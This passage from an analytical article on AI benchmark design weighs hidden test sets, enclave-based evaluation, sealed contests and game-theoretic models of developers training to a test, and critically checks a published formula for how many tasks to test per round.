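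With this arrangement, the evaluator can test the entire pool every round without showing any tasks to a developer. The number of tasks then depends mainly on the cost of running them, and what the scores reveal is another reason to use many. But leading AI companies guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, more closely than almost anything else they own. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that giving the weights to a third party is often infeasible, and that relying on one central tester limits how often anyone can test and raises costs for smaller participants.

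Secure hardware could let a developer and an evaluator run a test without trusting each other with their secrets. Processors with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure in which the evaluator first writes its test against a mock version of the model's interface. The developer then sends its weights, and the evaluator its tasks, over encrypted connections to the enclave, the only place where the two are brought together. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a further step in which the hardware signs a statement of which model and test it ran. The result goes into a public registry, so users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

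Researchers have already built prototypes, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Medical AI is further along. *Double Blind Evals* reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a platform for testing models on patient data that never leaves the hospital or other institution holding it, and has tested encrypted imaging models in a secure cloud environment.

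For commercial language models, the developer still has to agree to load its model into the enclave, and both sides must trust the chip maker. Agents are harder to run entirely inside an enclave because many of their tasks involve websites and outside services. Wang and colleagues consider existing trusted hardware poorly suited to agents that work from changing screens and use other companies' models. The enclave also protects only what stays inside it, so both sides must agree in advance which outputs may leave.

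Al-Lawati and colleagues propose changing the form of the tasks instead. When a language model reads a question, it stores intermediate numbers for each word and uses them to write its answer. An evaluator could release those numbers without the words. A model could then answer the question, but its developer would lack the text that ordinary training requires.

The idea is not yet ready for practical use. Each model stores different numbers, so someone has to translate them. Attackers have also recovered text from the numbers stored by some older designs. The method suits single questions far better than agent tasks, where each action changes what the agent sees next.

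### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji suggest an occasional contest modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers ask the public for difficult tasks, select a varied set and encrypt it. They also publish a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the tasks. Developers then commit to a fixed version of each model before the organisers run every entry on the same software. Once the scores are out, the organisers publish the tasks and the scoring code.

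Developers know the format, computing limits and scoring rules in advance, but not whether the tasks will involve reasoning, information extraction or something else. This makes the contest harder to prepare for than a benchmark with new questions of a familiar type. A developer can still try many variants privately, but it has to choose one before seeing any tasks or scores.

The rules are harder to enforce when a model stays on its developer's servers. The company could change the model during the contest or pass difficult questions to another system, and the organisers might not notice. Cruz and Aji therefore recommend reporting these models separately from those the organisers run themselves.

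Publishing everything uses up the whole set of tasks in each contest. A small set saves money, but the ranking may then depend on which skills the committee happened to include. Nobody had run the contest when Cruz and Aji proposed it, so it is unclear whether enough people would write good new tasks each time.

### The case against secrecy

Cruz and Aji's plan to publish afterwards addresses a serious complaint about private benchmarks, which is that outsiders can't repeat the test, study which tasks a system failed or check the scoring. Truong and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who sells services to developers might shape a hidden test to suit its clients without outsiders knowing.

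Ordinary mistakes may be a bigger danger than favouritism. On one of Trashchenkov's hidden cases, all three agents correctly located a fault in the same part of a network, but the scoring program marked them wrong. The reference program shared code with the scoring program, so it hadn't revealed the error. Trashchenkov found the error only by looking into why every agent had failed in the same way.

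Anyone can check a public benchmark for errors. Cruz and Aji cite researchers who corrected errors in GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original questions, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected set. If GSM8K had been private, readers would probably still think the two models were equally good at it.

Some critics conclude that evaluators should publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise, "private content and public design". Content means the questions, the answer key, the rule for judging answers and the way scores are combined. Design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well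 scores predict university grades.

The compromise lets readers judge whether a test has a sensible aim. They could see, for example, that a "general intelligence" score rests mostly on coding questions. But they can't find wrong answers in the key, and developers learn what type of task to prepare for. An evaluator who uses tasks only once can let readers check for errors by publishing the tasks after retiring them, as ArxivRoll does. One who reuses tasks could let an independent reviewer inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, though one more person would then have seen them.

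### When a private test measures something else

A hidden test can also mislead readers if it measures a different mix of skills than its public description suggests. Dave and colleagues examined this in one experiment with their simulation, in which developers learn only from scores. Six simulated companies competed on 13 benchmarks that weighted skills differently. The researchers compared published scores with simulated customers' satisfaction, first with every benchmark public and then with every benchmark private.

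In runs where language models made the companies' decisions, keeping test tasks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) in all ten runs. When simple rules made the decisions instead, privacy narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks and widened it on four.

The clinical benchmark, for example, mainly tests medical knowledge, but the other benchmarks have led the companies to invest more in reasoning. Dave and colleagues assume that hidden tasks never match the public description exactly, so making the benchmark private shifts some of its weight from knowledge to reasoning. This raises scores even though the models are no better at what clinical users need.

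That assumption accounts for nearly all of the result. When the hidden tasks had the same weights as the public ones, no benchmark got consistently better or worse. In the rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same skills with different weights, and almost none came from companies changing what they worked on. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about whether secrecy stops developers from gaming a test. It does give evaluators a reason to compare their hidden tasks with their public examples, for instance by running several reference systems on both and looking for any that do unexpectedly well on one.

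## Why a hidden random selection changes what developers train for

Hiding tasks can help keep scores accurate. It may also lead developers to train for a wider range of work, because they can't tell what the next test will contain. Truong and colleagues study this as a one-round game in *Strategic Evaluation*. A June 2026 copy of the paper has the footer of NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but the footer alone doesn't establish that the conference accepted it.

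In this section, a task is a whole dataset, and a model's score on it is the average the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Leaked questions therefore don't affect scores in the game. The concern is training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of work a benchmark contains. Chen and colleagues give the examples of writing training data in the benchmark's format and tuning a model with feedback that follows the benchmark's scoring rules. Many benchmarks have no rule against either.

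### The one-round game

The task universe, F, contains every task that matters for real use. Each task has a weight for its social importance, such as how often people need it, and the weights add up to one. The evaluator wants developers to build the model with the highest weighted average over the whole universe, but knows only some of the tasks in it. The developer also knows only some, and may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't. It does not know exactly which ones the evaluator holds. The game has three steps:

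1. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants the highest published score.

Suppose the universe has three equally important tasks: coding, mathematics and answering medical questions in Swahili. The evaluator has datasets for coding and mathematics but has never thought of the Swahili task. The developer knows about all three and divides a fixed training budget among them. Its score on each task is the square root of that task's share of the budget, so a quarter of the budget gives 50% and the whole budget gives 100%. Training on one task doesn't help with the others.

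Society does best if the developer spends a third of its budget on each task, which gives 58% on all three. But if the evaluator publishes its two datasets in advance, the developer spends half its budget on each of them. It then scores 71% on both coding and mathematics and zero on Swahili medicine, which averages 47% over the three tasks.

Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whenever a fixed, published set leaves something out, some possible missing tasks and weights make the developer's best choice differ from society's. Their proof takes a model that doesn't have the top published score and adds a missing task on which that model beats the others by enough to outweigh everything else. This is a worst case, and the loss could be small if, for example, practice in coding also improved answers to medical questions in Swahili.

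A developer may not need to train on the whole published set. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark's datasets as voters and the competing models as candidates, then calculates the smallest share of datasets a developer must train on to put a particular model first.

### One hidden task

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its datasets secret and announces that it will draw one at random. The developer's expected score is then the average of its model's task scores, weighted by how likely the developer thinks each task is to be drawn. The developer therefore trains for the tasks it believes the evaluator might test. If it thinks all three tasks are equally likely, it divides its budget equally among them, even though the evaluator has no Swahili dataset.

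If the score in each subject grows with the square root of the budget spent on it, the best budget shares are proportional to the squares of the subjects' chances of being selected. The table lists coding, mathematics and Swahili medicine in that order.

| Chance the developer gives each task | Share of training budget | Scores | Average over the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58%, 58%, 58% | 58% |
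| 40%, 40%, 20% | 44%, 44%, 11% | 67%, 67%, 33% | 56% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 71%, 71%, 0% | 47% |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 94%, 6%, 0% | 97%, 24%, 0% | 40% |

In the third row, the developer has correctly guessed that the evaluator tests only coding and mathematics, so secrecy achieves nothing. In the last row, the developer thinks the evaluator nearly always tests coding, and the result is worse than if the evaluator had published both datasets.

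Truong and colleagues limit the loss using the total variation distance between the developer's belief and the social weights. To calculate this distance, take the difference between the two probabilities for each task, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no tasks in common. For the second row of the table, it is half of 0.067 + 0.067 + 0.133, or about 0.13. The theorem is:

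loss ≤ 4B × total variation distance

B is the most that two models' scores on the same task can differ, which is 1 if scores run from 0 to 100%.

The proof compares society's best model with the one the developer chooses. The chosen model is at least as good under the developer's belief. It can be worse under society's weights only if switching from the belief to those weights lowers its average or raises the other model's. Truong and colleagues show that neither average can change by more than 2B times the distance, so the chosen model can be worse by at most 4B times the distance.

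This bound is very loose. In the second row it allows a loss of 53 percentage points, when the actual loss is about 2. A more careful calculation halves the bound, because changing the probabilities moves a share of the weight equal to the distance, and so changes an average by at most B times the distance. The original bound gives no information once the distance reaches 0.25, since no loss can exceed B, and the distance in the third row is 0.33. The theorem shows that the loss is small when the developer's belief is close to the social weights, but an evaluator can't use it to predict how large the loss will be.

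### How many tasks to draw in a single round

Secrecy alone changes what the developer trains for in this game. If the evaluator secretly tested every dataset it held and published the average, each model would have the same expected score as under a single random draw, so the developer would make the same choice. A random draw from a published pool would give the developer no reason to train for anything outside that pool.

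In a single round, the number of tasks tested, k, has no effect on a developer who cares only about its expected score. The evaluator might as well use all its datasets, since that gives the least noisy result. The incentive argument for a small k depends on later rounds, when the developer has learned from earlier ones.

A developer who cares about rank may behave differently even in one round. Suppose only first place matters, and a rival has divided its training equally and scores 58% on all three tasks. A developer who ignores Swahili medicine scores 0% on it and 71% on the other two. If the evaluator picks k of the three tasks at random, the narrower model wins two times in three when k is 1, although its average across all three is 11 points lower. It wins one time in three when k is 2, and never when k is 3. Testing more tasks can therefore encourage broader training among developers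 who compete for first place.

### What the developer has to know and believe

Secrecy broadens training only if the developer knows about important tasks that the evaluator has missed. Truong and colleagues consider this realistic because large AI companies invest heavily in measuring new abilities. They mention OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath and FrontierScience, benchmarks of advanced mathematics and science.

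Truong and colleagues also used a simulation with 400 tasks to test how much the developer's knowledge matters. They used 48 AI systems' results on MMLU-Pro to estimate how much each task depended on eight skills. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which required only four of the skills. Publishing more of those 90 tasks did not lead the developer to train for the other four skills. When the evaluator kept its selection secret, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of its own came close to the best result for society. Most of the gap to that result remained when the developer had broad knowledge but too few samples, or many samples from a narrow range. The developer was programmed to maximise its expected score, so the simulation can't show whether a real company would respond this way.

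The developer must also believe that the evaluator might test those extra tasks. In the three-task example, this belief is false, and society benefits from the mistake. A company that has studied the evaluator's earlier publications, staff or public examples may guess more accurately which tasks will be tested, and so have less reason to train broadly.

This is a problem for the compromise that Truong and colleagues recommend elsewhere, which is to hide a test's questions but publish its design. Developers can learn from a detailed specification what they can safely ignore. If it lists only coding and mathematics, the developer's belief becomes the one in the third row of the table, even if every question stays secret.

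Developers may also tailor their training to known benchmarks less than the game assumes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers estimated models' capabilities from nine benchmarks that they thought developers had optimised for, and again from ten that they thought developers had not. The first estimates were only 0.12 units higher on the study's capability scale, which was not a statistically significant difference. But an average over many models can hide large effects in a few, and the study predates the 2026 models with the largest measured drops on altered tests.

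### Earlier arguments for keeping people guessing

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of hiding what a test will cover to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. The paper also describes how some American law schools responded to a published ranking formula by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some by creating jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

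Ederer and colleagues analyse an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. At equal rates of pay, the worker does only the easier task. The employer can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because they don't know which it is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because the worker can choose the one that pays more for the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no choice of openly stated contracts with fixed rates can ensure that the worker does both tasks, whichever one the worker finds easier.

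One solution is for the employer to toss a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate, and to keep the result from the worker until the work is done. A worker who does only one task might receive the low rate for all of it, so a worker who dislikes risk does some of each. The employer has to pay more in total to compensate the worker for the uncertainty. An open contract is better if the worker has no private information or doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the employer doesn't care enough about getting both tasks done.

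This argument requires the developer to be averse to risk, whereas Truong and colleagues assume that it is indifferent to risk. Their developer trains broadly because it expects a broad test and gains most from its first efforts on each task. If it were somewhat averse to risk, it would train even more broadly when the evaluator draws only one task. In the example with chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, a developer who valued the logarithm of its score would spend 20% of its budget on Swahili medicine instead of 11%. Whether a small k encourages or discourages broad training therefore depends partly on whether the developer cares more about avoiding a bad score or getting a spectacular one.

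The two papers also treat balance between tasks differently. Truong and colleagues measure social benefit as a weighted average, so a very high coding score can make up for a zero in medicine. The employer in Ederer and colleagues' model gives extra weight to the neglected task. An evaluator looking for dangerous gaps in an AI's abilities has priorities closer to that employer's.

Secrecy can also backfire. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken*, Truong and colleagues discuss research on hidden rules for classifying people, such as those for deciding who gets a loan. A hidden rule can become less accurate when its designer doesn't know what applicants believe about it. Applicants who share information can also work out more of the rule than others can. AI developers who pooled their results on a hidden benchmark could gain a similar advantage over newcomers.

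### Tuning every model before the test

Another remedy is to give every model the same extra training on examples of the benchmark's task before testing it, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed in 2025. This makes special preparation for the benchmark less useful, without hiding what it measures. In an ICML 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues call this method tune-before-test and analyse how developers would respond to it.

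In Chen and colleagues' game, each model has an underlying quality that developers know but the evaluator doesn't. Developers can raise their scores through benchmark-specific training, which costs money, and their reward depends on rank. The game has an equilibrium if each developer can choose a fixed amount of training that it wouldn't want to change, given what the others are doing.

They prove that in any such equilibrium no developer does benchmark-specific training and the ranking follows underlying quality. But no such equilibrium exists if even one developer could overtake the model just above its own for less than the higher rank is worth. Suppose two models would score 80% and 79% without benchmark-specific training, first place is worth an extra $10 million, and gaining two points costs $1 million. The second developer has good reason to train so that it overtakes the first, and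 the first then has reason to respond. Once the second developer can no longer win, it would rather stop training and save its money. But then the first can stop too, and overtaking becomes worthwhile again.

Extra training has diminishing returns, so tuning every model first makes it more expensive for a developer to overtake a rival. With enough tuning, overtaking costs every developer more than it is worth, so doing no special training becomes an equilibrium.

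Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, treating larger models as having higher underlying quality. Without prior tuning, as few as 18 training steps of eight examples each would change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more steps, or over three million examples. This figure comes from extending curves fitted to shorter training runs, so its exact value means little, but the estimated increase is very large.

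Much less tuning might be enough. In an example where a higher rank is worth 1,000 steps of training, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of tuning would remove the incentive to overtake. But their formula leaves out a constant factor, so the real number could be many times larger.

These results assume that developers know the quality of one another's models, that scores contain no noise, and that a better model keeps its advantage as training continues. The endless race also depends on the reward jumping when one model passes another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies developers who want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible, so a small improvement brings only a small gain. An equilibrium then exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough. In data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, which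 gives users access to many companies' models, developers improved more in categories where they lagged but kept some of their strengths.

### What each remedy demands of the evaluator

An evaluator can easily run a hidden selection through an ordinary API, without the model's weights or training data. But the evaluator has to keep developers uncertain about the range of possible tasks, and can't observe what they believe. Announcing that the test may include medical tasks in Swahili would help only while developers believed it.

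Tune-before-test doesn't depend on keeping the type of task secret, but the evaluator needs suitable training examples for every dataset. It also needs either the model's weights, which many companies guard, or a tuning service run by the developer. The amount of computing rises with the number of tasks. Tuning ten models on each of 12 datasets, at 3,000 steps each, takes 360,000 steps per round. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning can make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts. A customer who buys the untuned model may not get the performance that the ranking suggests.

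The remedies also address different problems. In the three-task example, tuning every model on coding and mathematics would make the ranking on those two tasks fairer, but would give developers no reason to work on Swahili medicine. A hidden selection might give them a reason, but it could still favour a company that had guessed the test's contents correctly. An evaluator could combine the two by drawing a dataset in secret and then tuning every model on similar examples. The evaluator would need those examples ready for every dataset it might draw, and if the tuning ran on a developer's servers, the developer would learn which dataset the evaluator had drawn.

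## A formula for the number of tasks per round, and how it performs

A developer who can't tell what the next test will cover has reason to train broadly, but each round gives it more evidence about what the evaluator tests. *Strategic Evaluation* extends the one-round game to many rounds and derives a formula for k, the number of tasks per round. The formula balances the noise in the scores against what developers learn from the tasks they see. In the formula, a task can be a single question or a whole dataset, as long as its score lies between 0 and 1.

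### How the developer learns the test

In each round of the game, the developer chooses a model, the evaluator draws k tasks at random and publishes the model's average score, and the developer adds those tasks to its record. After t rounds, the developer has seen m = kt tasks. If the evaluator runs the models on its own machines, m stays at zero.

Counting tasks doesn't account for what developers learn from scores. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, companies learn from each score at a rate that doesn't depend on how many tasks the score is based on, so a small k would do little to slow their learning.

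Truong and colleagues begin with the best case for society. The developer knows about every task that matters, and before the first round it expects the evaluator to test each one in proportion to its social importance. It therefore trains for exactly what society needs. It then updates this belief by Bayes' rule as tasks come in:

new belief = m/(m + |F|) × observed frequencies + |F|/(m + |F|) × starting belief

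|F| is the number of tasks that matter for real use. Suppose there are 400 of them. At 33 tasks per round, the developer has seen 396 after twelve rounds, and the observed frequencies make up half of its belief. They make up 13% at 5 tasks per round and 67% at 67.

The one-round theorem limits the loss to 4B times the total variation distance between the developer's belief and the social weights, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. That distance can't exceed 1 for the observed frequencies, and it is zero for the starting belief. For the mixture of the two, it is therefore at most m/(m + |F|), which gives the result for many rounds:

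residual misalignment ≤ 4B × m/(m + |F|)

Residual misalignment is the socially useful performance lost because the developer trains for the test instead of for everything that matters. If the evaluator always draws from the same distribution, m grows without limit and the bound rises towards 4B, though more slowly when k is smaller.

### Correcting what the test covers

The evaluator can respond by changing what it tests. In the version Truong and colleagues analyse, it looks for one gap in its coverage before each round. The chance that it finds a particular gap is proportional to how far that task's share of the test falls short of the task's social importance. The evaluator then gives a share ρ of the test, which they call the correction rate, to the neglected task and similar ones, and scales everything else down.

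Suppose coding, mathematics, law and Swahili-language medicine are equally important, so each should make up 25% of the test, but their actual shares are 50%, 35%, 15% and zero. Law falls short by 10 percentage points and Swahili medicine by 25. The evaluator therefore finds the gap in law with a probability of 10/35, or 29%, and the gap in Swahili medicine with a probability of 71%. If the evaluator finds the gap in Swahili medicine and adds only tasks of that kind, with ρ at 10%, the shares become 45%, 31.5%, 13.5% and 10%.

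The rule for finding gaps comes from a simple model of user complaints. A developer divides its effort among tasks in proportion to their share of the test, so its model does worst on the tasks the test covers least. Users encounter tasks at random and are more likely to complain the further the model falls short of how it would have performed if the developer had spread its effort evenly. An evaluator who acts on one complaint per round then finds gaps with exactly the probabilities in the example.

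Complaints may be a poor guide to the largest gaps. The model requires users to try the full range of tasks, but someone whose first medical question in Swahili gets a useless answer may stop asking. Truong and colleagues list other ways to find gaps, including incident reports, audits of coverage by language or type of reasoning, and checks of whether model rankings change when the evaluator uses a different subset of tasks.

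Correction also makes the developer's record go out of date. Each round adds k observations, while a share ρ of the old ones no longer describes the test:

new m = k + (1 − ρ) × old m

The record stops growing when the k new observations equal the ρm that expire, so m settles at k/ρ. At 33 tasks per round, m settles at 330 observations if the correction rate is 10% and 3,300 if it is 1%. After twelve rounds, m has reached 72% of its final level at the 10% rate but only 11% at the 1% rate.

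Observations expire in this way only if the evaluator changes the kinds of task it tests. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, plans to introduce at least 40 new private problems every six months. These come from the same distribution as its 80 public problems, so ρ stays at zero. The plan also allows for adding another language, which would count as correction if it filled a gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter from the same research group as the formula, warns that developers can still exploit a benchmark that replaces its items without hiding the distribution they come from.

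Correction limits misalignment in a second way, because the test itself moves closer to what matters. Truong and colleagues prove that this part of the loss is at most:

(1 − ρ)^t × √(D₀/2) + ε

D₀ measures how far the original test was from the social weights, and its effect shrinks by a share ρ every round. The remaining term, ε, comes from the randomness of finding one gap at a time. According to the main text, ε shrinks when ρ is small, but the appendix proof gives a limit that doesn't depend on ρ. In the case the paper plots, ε is about 0.4, so the guarantee still allows a loss of about 40 percentage points after any number of rounds.

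Other theoretical work suggests that repeated correction may not bring steady progress. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies benchmarks that alternate between collecting new data and fitting a model to it. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that label errors make the limits stricter. Its setup has no developer trying to predict a hidden test, so the result is a general caution about repeated correction.

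### Balancing noise against leakage

The formula adds two costs. One is the variance of the average score, σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores from task to task. The other is the leakage term, m/(m + |F|), with the factor 4B left out. Once m has settled at k/ρ, the leakage term equals k/(ρ|F| + k). Truong and colleagues write a for ρ|F|, which can be read as the number of tasks' worth of coverage that the evaluator renews in a round. The loss per round is then:

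L(k) = σ²/k + k/(a + k)

An extra task reduces the noise term at a rate of σ²/k² and raises the leakage term at a rate of a/(a + k)². The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal. Taking the square root of each side gives σ(a + k) = √a × k, and solving for k gives the best number of tasks:

k* = σa/(√a − σ)

The formula works only if a is greater than σ². When k is very large, adding a task reduces noise by about σ²/k² and increases leakage by about a/k². If a is σ² or less, the reduction in noise is always larger, so the evaluator should test as many tasks as it can. An evaluator that renews almost nothing will eventually reveal its whole distribution at any k, so it might as well get a precise score.

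When a is much larger than σ², k* is close to σ√a. The best number of tasks then doubles if the noise doubles or the rate of correction quadruples. Truong and colleagues explain that faster correction permits a larger k because each observation goes out of date sooner. A larger task universe has the same effect because each observation reveals a smaller part of it.

### The simulation with 400 questions

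Truong and colleagues tested the formula on the 400 simulated tasks from their one-round game. Each task is a question from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subject areas (Truong and Koyejo, *AI Measurement Science*, 2025). As before, the evaluator starts with 90 questions that need only four of the eight skills.

A simulated model has a strength in each skill, and the squares of its strengths can add up to at most 1, so improving one skill means giving up some of another. The model's score on a question is the sum of its strengths, each multiplied by how much the question uses that skill. The game ran for 200 rounds, with 1 to 64 tasks per round and correction rates from zero to 20%.

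Misalignment kept growing without correction, and grew faster when k was larger. With correction, it rose for a while and then fell. Total misalignment over the 200 rounds was highest when the evaluator tested many tasks and corrected slowly. Truong and colleagues point out that many real benchmarks fit this description by default, because their owners publish every task and seldom update them.

They then added up the noise and misalignment over all 200 rounds and looked for the k with the lowest total. They repeated this with a pool of artificial tasks.

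| Correction rate (ρ) | a | Best k by the formula | Best k in the simulation, MMLU-Pro | Best k in the simulation, artificial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 9.66 | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 40 | 11.52 | 34 | 30 |

The formula recommends about three times the best number of tasks per round, k, at the lower correction rate and a third of the best number at the higher one. It correctly predicts that k should rise when correction becomes ten times faster, but only by 19%, whereas the best k in the MMLU-Pro simulation rose from 3 to 34.

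Truong and colleagues describe the formula's result at 1% as close to the best value. They say that at 10% the loss curve is so flat that a wide range of k does nearly as well, and that the formula's answer falls within that range. They conclude that the formula is a serviceable design rule. A flat curve would make the error at 10% harmless in this simulation, but the formula doesn't predict a flat curve. Under its own loss function, the loss is 30% higher with 34 tasks than with 11.52.

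Two simplifications in the formula probably explain much of the disagreement. First, it assumes that the developer's record has already reached its final size. At a correction rate of 1%, the record takes 100 rounds to reach 63% of that size, and a small k keeps it short in the meantime, so the formula undervalues a small k in a run of 200 rounds. Second, the formula uses only the limit based on what the developer has learned and leaves out the other limit, which falls as the test improves. At a correction rate of 10%, correction soon makes the test resemble what matters, so the developer can learn a lot about it without doing much harm.

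### The noise setting

The rest of this section checks the published formula by applying it to new values and comparing it with the published charts. Truong and colleagues do not report these calculations.

Both of the formula's answers, 9.66 and 11.52, assume that σ is √2, or about 1.41. But the proof of the formula assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of such scores is at most 0.5.

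The simulation appears to have had much less noise. In a chart that adds up noise and misalignment over 200 rounds, some settings have a total of 0.39. If σ were √2, noise alone would add up to at least 6.25, even with 64 tasks per round, the most in the chart. A total of 0.39 is possible only if σ is about 0.35 or less. With σ at 0.35, the formula gives one task per round at a correction rate of 1% and two at 10%, whereas the best numbers in the MMLU-Pro simulation were 3 and 34. The formula's apparent agreement with the simulation at the 1% rate therefore depends on a value of σ that the simulation can't have had.

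Using the largest possible value, 0.5, doesn't produce a usable recommendation either. With a at 40, k* is 3.4, and a score from that few tasks has a standard error of 27 percentage points, even more than in the earlier example with five tasks.

### How much noise matters

The formula gives so few tasks because it weights one unit of variance the same as one unit of misalignment. A standard error of 10 points is a variance of 0.1², or 0.01, so it counts the same as a model being one point less useful on average. Few people who rely on a leaderboard would consider these equally bad.

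Changing the units of the scores can change the best number of tasks, even when the test and the developers stay the same. If scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, variance becomes 10,000 times larger and misalignment 100 times larger, and the best number of tasks rises from 3.4 to about 151.

An evaluator can avoid this by stating how much it cares about noise. Multiplying the variance by a weight w gives:

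L(k) = w × σ²/k + k/(a + k)

This has the same effect as replacing σ with √w × σ, so the best number of tasks becomes:

k* = √w × σ × a/(√a − √w × σ)

The table uses pass/fail tasks with σ at its maximum of 0.5. The value of a is 40, which corresponds to 400 tasks that matter and a correction rate of 10%.

| Weight on variance (w) | Best number of tasks (k*) | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
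| 1 | 3.4 | 27 points |
| 10 | 13 | 14 points |
| 25 | 26 | 10 points |
| 50 | 51 | 7 points |
| 100 | 151 | 4 points |
| 150 | 1,220 | 1.4 points |
| 160 or more | No finite optimum | Falls as long as k grows |

The recommended number of tasks is very sensitive to the weight near 100, which might seem a natural choice because it treats a standard error of one point as being as bad as losing one point of useful performance. Lowering the weight from 100 to 50 cuts the recommended number to a third, and raising it to 150 multiplies the number by eight. By choosing a weight between 1 and 160, an evaluator could use the formula to justify almost any test size.

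The best number of tasks also depends on how noise is measured in the loss. In the same example, replacing the variance with the standard error, with no extra weight, would raise the best number from 3.4 to about 5.5.

The weight expresses a preference, so it can't be calculated from statistics. *Optimal Aggregation Mechanisms for AI Benchmarking and Platinum Benchmarks* describes a related game in which a benchmark's designer decides how much each item should count. The best choice depends on how precisely each item measures ability, how hard it is for developers to improve on it and which improvements the designer considers most valuable for society. The designer has to state those priorities before anyone can calculate the best choice.

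Evidence from real leaderboards suggests that a very precise score can still leave large gaps in coverage. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated how much two models' abilities could differ without a difference in their benchmark scores. On three leaderboards, this uncertainty was 52 to 127 times as large as the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, and adding questions to the same benchmarks would not reduce it. In a more direct test, Wang randomly split 12 benchmarks into a visible half and a hidden half 500 times, and the top model changed in 92% of the trials.

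The ratios come from a worst-case calculation, and the leaderboards already had many questions, so their noise was small. For an evaluator with thousands of questions, the ratios are a reason to look for new kinds of task before adding more of the same. They don't show how much weight to give noise in a round of 33 tasks.

### When faster correction means fewer tasks

Truong and colleagues' claim that faster correction permits more tasks per round holds in the formula only above a certain correction rate. With no extra weight on noise, the recommended number of tasks, k*, falls as a rises from σ² to 4σ² and grows after that. Truong and colleagues set σ to √2, so the turning point is at a = 8. Raising the correction rate from 1% to 2% therefore lowers k* from 9.66 to 8.

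A higher weight w on noise moves the turning point to 4wσ², which is 100 when w is 100 and σ is 0.5. With 400 tasks that matter, the formula then gives 151 tasks per round at a correction rate of 10%, 100 at 25% and 133 at 100%.

Secrecy has little value to an evaluator who corrects slowly, because developers will learn most of the distribution at any sensible k, and an extra task gives away little more. Faster correction makes secrecy worth protecting, which favours a smaller k. Once correction is fast enough, developers' observations go out of date so quickly that the evaluator can test more tasks.

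### How much harm learning the test does

The leakage term comes from an upper bound on misalignment, 4B × m/(m + |F|), which soon stops being useful. Once m is more than a third of |F|, the bound exceeds B, the largest possible loss, and no longer rules out any loss. With 400 tasks that matter, this happens after five rounds of 33 tasks or two rounds of 67.

In the long run, m is k/ρ, so the bound is useful only when k is below a third of a. When a is 40, k can be at most 13 tasks per round. The formula leaves out the factor 4B, which avoids an impossible loss, but the proof doesn't justify the omission. If B is 1 and noise has no extra weight, putting the factor back lowers the best k from 3.4 to 1.6.

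The formula also assumes that a developer learning what is on the test always does harm. But a developer can exploit that knowledge only where the test differs from what matters. If the test covered every task in proportion to its importance, full knowledge of it would be harmless, because a developer who optimised for the test would also be doing what is best for society.

The proof leaves this out by assuming that the observed tasks are at the maximum distance, 1, from the social weights. An evaluator could instead multiply the leakage term by the actual distance, D. D is 0.775 if the evaluator draws evenly from 90 of 400 equally important tasks, and 0.1 if it draws evenly from 360 of them. With no extra weight on noise, σ = 0.5 and a = 40, the best k is 3.9 in the first case and 13 in the second. This is still approximate, because the observed frequencies match the test's true distribution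 only after many observations.

Tasks that share skills reduce the harm further. Even when they don't share any, the simulated game allows much less damage than the formula does. Suppose every question needed only one of the eight skills, all eight were equally common, and the evaluator tested only four. A model with equal strength in every skill would score about 35% on every question. A model built only for the four tested skills would score 50% on questions that need those skills and zero on the rest, or 25% on average. Society would therefore lose about 10 points if the developer had perfect knowledge of the test, while the leakage term would approach 100.

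Misalignment in the published simulation was lower still. One chart shows it near or below 0.006 over 200 rounds, and the totals in another imply an average of about 0.04 per round for some of the worst settings. With 32 tasks per round and no correction, the formula's leakage term after 200 rounds is 0.94. A formula that exaggerates the harm this much will usually give too few tasks.

### What counts as a task

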